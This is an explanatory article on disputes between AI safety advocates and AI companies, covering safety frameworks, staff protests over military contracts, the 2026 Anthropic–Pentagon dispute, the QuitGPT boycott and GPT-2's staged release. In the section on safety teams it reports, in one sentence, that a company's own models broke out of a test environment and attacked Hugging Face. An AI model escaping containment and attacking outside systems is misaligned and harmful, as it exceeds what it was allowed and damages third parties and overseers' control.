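# Confrontations between AI safety advocates and AI companies, and their effects on safety work

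## The companies, their critics and the forms of pressure

Confrontations between AI safety advocates and AI companies are disputes over what the companies build, what they release and what they promise about safety. A safety advocate is anyone inside or outside a company who presses it to reduce severe risks from AI, including the risk that people lose control of the systems. The disputes have been frequent since 2018, when employees of large technology firms began organising against particular projects. They have included open letters, resignations, a boardroom dismissal, bills, lawsuits and street protests.

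A few companies, known as frontier AI companies or labs, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model, or started to, and together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Many advocates are concerned about far larger harms, up to human extinction.

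### Who decides inside a company

On paper, OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes every final decision on release under the *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy the company adopted in April 2025. The same person is responsible for accepting any risk that remains once safeguards are in place and for finding the resources for safety work. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, and OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster".

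OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive and may reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, receives briefings on the safety evaluations of major models, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The board's authority is real, but it can only use it on matters it hears about in time.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether to go ahead with training or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they need approval from both in advance if the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that rivals' models already pose much the same danger. The Trust is a body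 of five people whom Anthropic has tried to insulate from any financial interest in the company. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect most of the board within four years.

Safety work also competes for money and computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models had a computing overhead of about 20 percent in August 2026. The company could have sold that capacity or used it to train models, so even a safety demand that sounds technical can be expensive to meet.

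### Teams, frameworks, cards and evaluators

Most disputes concern four instruments. The simplest is the safety team, a group of employees who test models for dangerous abilities, design safeguards or study how to keep models under control. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company still has one. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after the company's own models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects, and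 nobody seems to have lost a job. Whether this counts as disbanding the team depends on how one views its purpose.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds. OpenAI, for example, treats a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and requires adequate safeguards before such a model is released. A model is "Critical" if it could, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it needs safeguards during development too. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included conditions for halting a release, and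 eight included conditions for halting development.

The companies write these documents and can rewrite them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anthropic had earlier committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. In the 2026 policy, it recommends standards for the whole industry but declines to promise that it will meet them alone. It argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development. OpenAI's policy similarly allows it to relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without one, provided that OpenAI admits the change publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the rival.

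SB 53 has made some of this compulsory. A large frontier developer must publish a framework, comply with it and make no materially false statement about its compliance. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The company still chooses most of what its framework promises. OpenAI now keeps a separate document for such legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its voluntary one.

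A system card, or model card, is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and risks. California requires such a report by the time a model is released, and a system card meets the requirement. A large developer's report must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Anthropic has added Risk Reports every three to six months, which are not tied to a particular launch. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these go beyond system cards because the company must assess overall risk and explain why it decided to continue.

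A small number of outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, test AI companies' models or check their claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of the private ones, alongside a few government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and describes them as dependent on company goodwill. METR discloses that the companies whose models it studies have also given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model. This doesn't necessarily bias any particular finding, but it does mean that a company can end an awkward relationship more easily than the evaluator can.

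Outside evaluators' access to AI companies has improved a little. Most have never worked with a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), but METR piloted an assessment from inside a company in March 2026 and carried out a second with Redwood Research, another safety research group, in July and August. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the statute, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe.

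### What each group wants

Safety advocates agree more on the danger than on what to do about it. Some ask only for more thorough testing, or for staged release, in which a company publishes smaller versions of a model first and watches for misuse before releasing larger ones. Some oppose open weights, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it, because a company cannot recall a model once others have copied it. More ambitious demands are for pacing or a pause. Pacing means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A pause means halting the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until the companies meet certain conditions.

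The demands about speed stem from concern about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that once AI automates all AI research, each improvement will yield more and better automated researchers, and six months might then bring more algorithmic progress than humans had made in almost a decade. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and cautioned against reading the figures as the output of a model.

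AI ethics researchers focus on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. They founded institutions early, including the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 and the AI Now Institute in 2017. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treated them and the safety advocates as one community and credited its successes partly to a shared culture, but wondered whether its cohesion would last. That cohesion has since weakened, and the two camps have often opposed each other. Many ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting.

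Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that safety restrictions do more harm than they prevent, and some have organised to fight regulation. Investors want a return, which can make them impatient with delay but also nervous about scandal. Staff are harder to characterise because they may hold shares that rise in value with every release, yet may also be the first to see a reason against releasing something.

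Governments want to promote AI and also limit its risks. In the opening section of SB 53, California's legislators celebrate the state's lead in AI and, a few clauses later, warn of AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Officials may also be customers who want AI for military use.

### Working inside and pressing from outside

People who want to change a company have two broad strategies. The inside strategy is to seek influence through jobs, board seats, private advice and good relations with companies and officials. The outside strategy is to use public criticism, protest, litigation and legislation.

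Christiano's appointment is a clear case of the inside strategy, because he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee even though he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He expected that the company could reduce risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he wanted to help. In the same statement, he urged the rest of the world to judge AI developers by externally verifiable behaviour and results.

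An insider learns things that a protester cannot, and can object before a decision is final. In exchange, the insider usually agrees to confidentiality and may lend the company respectability it has not earned. An outsider can speak freely but often has to guess what the company is doing. The two also affect each other. A hostile campaign may make an insider's modest proposal look reasonable, or it may make executives suspicious of everyone who talks about risk. Scholars of social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for any rise or fall in support for a movement's moderates that its more extreme members cause. Backlash is the broader term for a hostile reaction that reduces the support or influence of the people applying pressure, or of their cause.

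### Sources of leverage

A demand needs bargaining power behind it. Belfield uses a definition from labour economics, in which bargaining power is the capacity to make disagreement costly for the other party while bearing one's own share of the cost. By that definition, AI researchers had strong bargaining power in 2020. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying "There aren't enough researchers to go around," and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Scarce employees can complain in order to change things, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, because their employer knows they might otherwise leave (exit).

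Researchers may be losing the leverage they get from being able to quit. Christiano cites a prediction by OpenAI that AI might be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. If AI did a company's research, losing researchers would hurt the company less.

Reputational pressure works on companies that need public approval. Belfield thought large technology firms were vulnerable to it because they sold mostly to consumers. A lab that relies on business contracts has fewer customers to lose to bad publicity, though it still has to recruit. Experts can also use their own reputations to apply pressure. Belfield argued that they persuade best when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach the people in charge and when they present a united front. He expected their opportunity to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed.

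Legal authority belongs to courts, regulators and prosecutors, and campaigners can only try to get them to use it. Board members, shareholders, legislators and the electorate can apply pressure by voting. Money can be used through investment, customer contracts or political spending, and the companies and their allies usually have far more of it than their critics. Disruption is available to people with little other leverage, but well-placed people use it too. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, which Belfield says helped to end forced arbitration for full-time staff.

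### Telling whether pressure worked

The same questions apply to any form of pressure, from a petition to a boardroom coup. What did people demand, and what leverage did they have? What did the company do, as distinct from what it announced? Was the change still in place a year or two later? What else did the episode lead to, such as new laws, imitators or a backlash?

The hardest part of assessing this pressure is determining what caused a company's decision. Suppose that a company plans to release a voice-cloning tool in May. In April campaigners deliver a petition with 40,000 signatures, and a week later the company postpones the launch, citing safety. The campaigners celebrate, but the engineers had known since March that the tool failed in noisy rooms, and the sales department had just seen a rival give away a similar product. The company has good reason to prefer the safety explanation,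 which is less embarrassing than the others, and the campaigners have no reason to contradict it. The petition may have settled a close argument among the executives, or it may have changed only the wording of the press release.

Real cases can be just as ambiguous. In April 2018, 50 researchers declared a boycott of the Korean university KAIST over its collaboration with an arms company, fearing that the university would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon "clarified", in Belfield's word, that it would not work on them. That may have been a concession, or KAIST may never have intended to develop them.

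Some evidence can narrow down why a company acted as it did: internal documents from before the pressure began, testimony from people who witnessed the decision and had nothing to gain, a similar company that faced no campaign and behaved differently, or a policy that the company dropped once attention moved elsewhere. Such evidence is rare, especially for the inside strategy, because advisers who privately try to talk an executive out of a bad decision usually leave no record, whether or not they succeed.

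## Staff protests over military contracts, from Google in 2018 to the Pentagon dispute of 2026

The first large staff revolt over a military AI contract took place at Google in 2018. The contract was for Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense had launched a year earlier to interpret drone video with AI. Google's role became public in March, and employees worried that the software would also help to aim drone strikes. Diane Greene, who led Google's cloud business, defended the deal at a company-wide meeting. The company called its work "non-offensive", according to a news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

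In a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, staff wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,100 people had signed by April 4, according to The Washington Times (2018), and about 4,000 eventually did. About a dozen employees resigned in May, according to the Software Ethics Casebook. One of them, quoted in Wccftech's *Google Goes Through First Known Mass Resignations*, said they could no longer recommend Google to job seekers and so saw little reason to stay. More than 200 academics also called on the company to end the work.

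In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI Principles. Pichai listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms, according to Data Center Dynamics. In October, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

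The staff wanted Google to cancel the contract and ban all warfare technology, but it let the contract run out and made a narrower pledge. Software that analyses drone footage might have passed the pledge's "principal purpose" test. Still, Google gave up work that its executives had defended only weeks before, so it is hard to argue that the company had already planned to leave. The privacy group EPIC, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), describes the principles as a response to the outcry.

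### Why the staff had leverage

Belfield attributes the success to several factors besides the shortage of AI specialists. Google's services need constant upkeep, so managers could not stockpile a product and wait out a dispute. Nor could they have replaced skilled researchers with a skeleton crew. Staff were also ready to leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of tech workers overall. But few of them belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking publicly even after they quit.

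In an appendix, Belfield applies a concept from political science, the veto player, meaning someone who must agree before a change can happen. Google's managers and the Pentagon apparently believed they were the only two parties to the deal, but the employees turned out to be a third. Their veto covered only Google, but it had wider effects because few prominent American AI organisations were then researching autonomous weapons for the government.

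Belfield expected some of these advantages to weaken. Universities were training more specialists, and a larger workforce might be less united because its members had not all met at the same small conferences. Staff were also tiring of fighting one project at a time. In August 2018 they learned that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and two employees complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

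Belfield also counted company mailing lists and chat rooms, which belonged to the employer, among the organisers' tools. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that after Maven, Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that organising became harder.

### Google drops the pledge

Google kept its promise on weapons for more than six and a half years. On February 4, 2025, it published revised principles that omitted the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the revision in a blog post, describing a "global competition" for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape (Fortune, 2025). They also argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, according to The Star's *Google pledge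 against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

That is a reason to work with the Pentagon, but a weaker reason to drop the surveillance pledge, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms. Google made the revision a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, though the timing alone does not prove a political motive. In 2018 the staff had asked for a policy that Google would enforce. Only Google could enforce the policy it adopted, and it could rewrite that policy without anyone's consent.

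### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the objection came from a company's management. Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the defence secretary), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

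The Pentagon insisted that it had no intention of spying on Americans, but it objected to a private company setting limits beyond those in law. Amodei, quoted in Farrant (2026), *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, answered that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably. A supplier is well placed to judge reliability, but the point about democratic values is a political judgement, and it is easier to see why officials resented hearing it from a contractor.

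The government retaliated on February 27. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the Pentagon normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also ordered military contractors and their partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). Formal notice followed on March 4, and two days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

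### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In March, a judge in California temporarily blocked the government, calling the designation "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", though Semafor noted that the Pentagon could still buy from someone else. On April 8, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

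In her full ruling on August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company would sabotage its own software. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory. The ruling had little immediate effect at the Pentagon, where Under Secretary Emil Michael announced on September 3 that Anthropic was still a designated risk for both the department and the defence industry.

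On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets officials exclude risky suppliers. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk under that law.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court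 had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The designation could cost Anthropic business while the litigation continues. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

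### Rival staff and OpenAI's contract

Employees of Anthropic's competitors came to its support before the deadline passed. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They accused the government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, which quotes that passage, counted 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI on February 28. The total was close to 900 by March 10 and later neared a thousand.

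More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter with similar demands to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as The Decoder reported. In March, employees of both companies filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute, according to Fortune (2026). (Staff at AI companies took up a broader question, the pace of AI development, in a statement that July.)

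OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff and the public that he shared Anthropic's red lines. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, he announced a deal between OpenAI and the Pentagon. The original terms, which the company published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allowed "all lawful purposes". They barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. They also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

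OpenAI said these terms were stronger than Anthropic's had been. It would run the models in its own cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved, and it argued that fully autonomous weapons would need models installed on the devices themselves. It also said the contract locked in the relevant laws and policies as they stood at the time, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing them.

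Critics quickly pointed out that the surveillance clause covered only "private information", so it might have allowed the military to analyse location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from commercial brokers. Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On March 2 OpenAI published added language prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Altman admitted to employees that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

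OpenAI changed its contract because of the criticism. The two versions are only days apart, and Altman's account of the reasons is embarrassing enough to be credible. It is harder to tell how much the staff influenced the change, since users and outside commentators were complaining at the same time. The published additions dealt only with surveillance and left the weapons clause unchanged.

It is also uncertain how much protection the new wording gives. It prohibits "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves room for argument about data the military collects incidentally. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that American governments have long stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but outsiders would struggle to find out what had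 happened on a classified network. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, thought the update addressed the problem with the first version. He added that people's safety should not depend on trusting either AI companies or spy agencies.

### QuitGPT

A consumer boycott called QuitGPT had begun earlier in February, after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers also objected that the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, used a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT. They asked people to stop using ChatGPT, cancel their subscriptions and spread the word. According to a copy of QuitGPT's website, the organisers argued that OpenAI was losing far more than it earned, that its users were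 young and progressive, and that a visible loss would make other chief executives "think twice" about siding with Trump. The Pentagon deal gave the campaign another grievance and a much larger audience.

QuitGPT claimed 700,000 supporters in February, 1.5 million by March 2 and more than 2.5 million soon afterwards. These figures include people who only shared the boycott on social media, so they are weak evidence of how many paying customers left. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, and even the largest figure is less than 0.3 percent of that number.

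App data are better evidence. Sensor Tower (2026), a market research firm, found that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent in one day on February 28 and averaged three times the previous month's level over the following days. Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads. The reaction was large and sudden, but it included people who had never heard of QuitGPT.

The boycott did not stop ChatGPT's growth. By June the app had reached a billion monthly users, faster than any app before it, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). QuitGPT was still campaigning that month, as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public. The boycott may have helped get the surveillance clause rewritten, but OpenAI kept the Pentagon contract.

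QuitGPT had suggested Google's Gemini as one of several alternatives. Within two months, Google was negotiating to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. SpaceWar's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that on April 27 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse. They argued that Google could not monitor what the military did with its models on networks cut off from the outside, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard. Google signed the contract the same day. It allows use for "any lawful government purpose", and Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, a concession OpenAI had not made, according to The Decoder.

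Google had turned down some military work before the April letter. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind's British staff responded to the Gemini deal by trying to form a union, which would be the first at a frontier AI company. Belfield had named the lack of unions as one of the staff's main weaknesses.

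### Who held the leverage

The protesters of 2026 asked for less than those of 2018. In the Maven letter, Google employees called for the company to leave the business of war, whereas the protesters who signed the joint letter of 2026 accepted military work and asked for two exceptions. They had less success than the 2018 protesters, even though senior people backed their letter and the head of a leading company had just publicly refused the Pentagon.

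The Pentagon was in a much stronger position by then because it had several suppliers. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours, and xAI and Google also agreed to supply models for classified use. Employees at any one company could no longer block the work. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" understood this and organized across two companies, but they needed both managements to hold out, and OpenAI's management agreed to a deal within about a day of the letter's publication.

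In 2026, executives facing staff pressure also had to weigh a new threat from the government. Google's managers could give up Maven in 2018 and lose only one customer, but the government now treated a refusal as grounds to cut a company off from other customers too, which gave executives more to fear from the Pentagon than from a few resignations.

Anthropic kept its two limits, won in one court and gained users. Its refusal kept Claude out of the disputed uses, but the military could use other models under looser terms. The advocates' clearest gain was the ban on surveillance with purchased data in the contract of a rival, OpenAI, which probably would not have written it if Anthropic had quietly conceded. Anthropic has told the D.C. Circuit that, if the September ruling stands, any American company could be punished for refusing a Pentagon demand.

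## Disputes over what to publish and release, 2019 to 2022

Google's staff could object to Project Maven because it had a named customer and a known purpose, but anyone can use a model published online. Until 2019, few AI researchers worried much about that. Researchers usually posted their code and trained models alongside their papers so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI, then a small San Francisco lab that had begun as a nonprofit, broke with this practice in February 2019, and most of the protest came from researchers who wanted it to release more.

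### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening line, it could write several paragraphs of plausible English, although it often needed a few attempts and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on February 14, OpenAI warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), along with the training code and dataset. It released a technical paper and a smaller model with 124 million parameters.

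OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could build the same thing, but hoped a delay would give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI reached its decision, drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. OpenAI's staff had spent much of 2018 playing with the model, and some urged colleagues not to release it before the American midterm elections. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, alarmed colleagues further by sharing fake news he or she had generated with it about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron also called the decision "symbolic". AI was improving fast, and Cameron thought that a field with no practice in withholding anything would be unprepared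 when it needed to. OpenAI also wanted to frame the debate before Google did, because Google researchers had just listed "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar system.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" and published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. It released a version with 774 million on August 20 and the full model on November 5. Between stages it looked for signs of misuse, and it let four outside research groups study the larger versions under a legal agreement.

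The groups found that GPT-2's text was convincing. In Cornell research that OpenAI reported in August, 72 percent of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the better samples. By November, Cornell's readers had given the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist or anarchist propaganda.

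OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9 percent or better, because even a small error rate produces many false accusations. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that it could not know of every threat. This was fairly weak evidence of safety, because the 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months and a competent propagandist would have no reason to disclose using it.

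### The researchers' objections

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised the largely negative reaction among language researchers, who thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. OpenAI had let a few journalists try GPT-2 before other scientists could, and one of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The company was also raising money at the time.

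Shevlane points out that a lab that calls its work newly dangerous is usually also claiming credit for something new. One researcher joked that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, "so it's dangerous now". The interviews don't support the charge that OpenAI's warning was merely a publicity stunt, since staff had worried about the model in private for months. But they show that the company wanted attention, if only to change other labs' habits.

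The digital rights group EFF had more substantial complaints. EFF argued that OpenAI had published a short list of possible harms without a rigorous assessment, and that outsiders could not check the list without the model. The company had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it. Nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake text that way, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

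EFF also worried about who would control the technology. Training large models already took so much computing power that a few companies dominated the field, and the custom of open publication was one of the few things that made them share their research. If OpenAI made secrecy respectable, other companies might also withhold their work, and research might come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants". EFF wanted OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

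OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that earlier tools such as Photoshop were a poor comparison, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The critics replied that researchers needed the model to build defences. Shevlane asked one of them, Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington, whether the world would be safer if someone handed out a thousand machine guns and a thousand bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that it would not, but said researchers should still be able to examine the guns. That is a reasonable argument for giving researchers access, but not for posting a model online, where anyone can get it.

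### Copies of GPT-2

The critics had strong leverage because they could build the model themselves. Zellers and his colleagues had wanted to study GPT-2 but found OpenAI's terms of access too restrictive. In May 2019 they presented a similar model of their own, Grover, which was designed to write fake news. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team published the training code, smaller versions and a detector, but gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email.

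In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish his copy unless someone changed his mind. He distrusted authority and had taken OpenAI for a big company hoarding information. He also found it "much cooler to do something scary". The work took about 200 hours. Google supplied the computing power, which Leahy valued at around $43,000, free through a programme for researchers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he described training the model for about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's.

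Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he had spoken to Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, who explained in detail how propagandists might use the model. Leahy liked Clark and took the risks more seriously afterwards, but still meant to publish. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that it was important to establish a norm of letting labs take their time over models that worried them, because one day such a model might be truly dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break that norm.

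This is an unusually clear case of persuasion, because Leahy published his intention beforehand and explained his reversal afterwards. Attention from people he admired may have helped persuade him. His reversal mattered less for GPT-2 than it seemed to at the time, since his copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of GPT-2 close to the full model in quality. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could replicate the model, so could a very large number of other people. Google, which wanted researchers to build large models on its own chips, had given them computing time too, worth about $500,000. They wasted most of it and thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. According to Gokaslan, the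 Google team asked them to publish quietly, to avoid stories about the company "giving out lots of dangerous compute".

In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, which could write in the style of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Salesforce said it had sought outside review from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and civil society. Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions and had not recommended release. Salesforce kept its answers to the questions confidential.

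Other companies also limited their releases. The start-up Hugging Face matched OpenAI's schedule, as did AI21 Labs in Israel, which thought the danger was exaggerated. The chipmaker Nvidia published the code for a much larger model but not the trained weights. Shevlane judged staged release a partial success because it had kept malicious users from getting a comparable model for four to seven months.

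### Access to GPT-3 through a paid interface

OpenAI handled the next model, GPT-3, differently. It delayed the paper for some months, then published it in May 2020 with no announcement beyond its authors' tweets. Cameron told Shevlane that they had made it "a really big, dull paper" on purpose, to avoid encouraging rivals. In June the company opened a paid interface, or API, that let customers send text to GPT-3 and receive its reply, while the model stayed on OpenAI's machines.

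The API addressed several of the problems with GPT-2, and one employee described it as "following up on some unfinished business" from that model. OpenAI could vet developers, monitor their use of GPT-3 and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Academics could study the model without having a copy that might leak, so they had less reason to build their own.

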